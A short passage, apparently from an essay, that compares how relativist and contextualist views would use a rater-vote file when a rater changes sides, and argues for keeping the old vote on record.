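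All three can work from the same file if it contains each rater's vote, the exact question, the date, and any reasons the rater gave. The difference matters in practice when a rater changes sides. A relativist would train a model of that rater's taste only on the new vote, while a contextualist could also use the old one as a true record of what the rater liked at the time. Neither should delete the old vote, because without it nobody could tell whether the rater's taste had changed.
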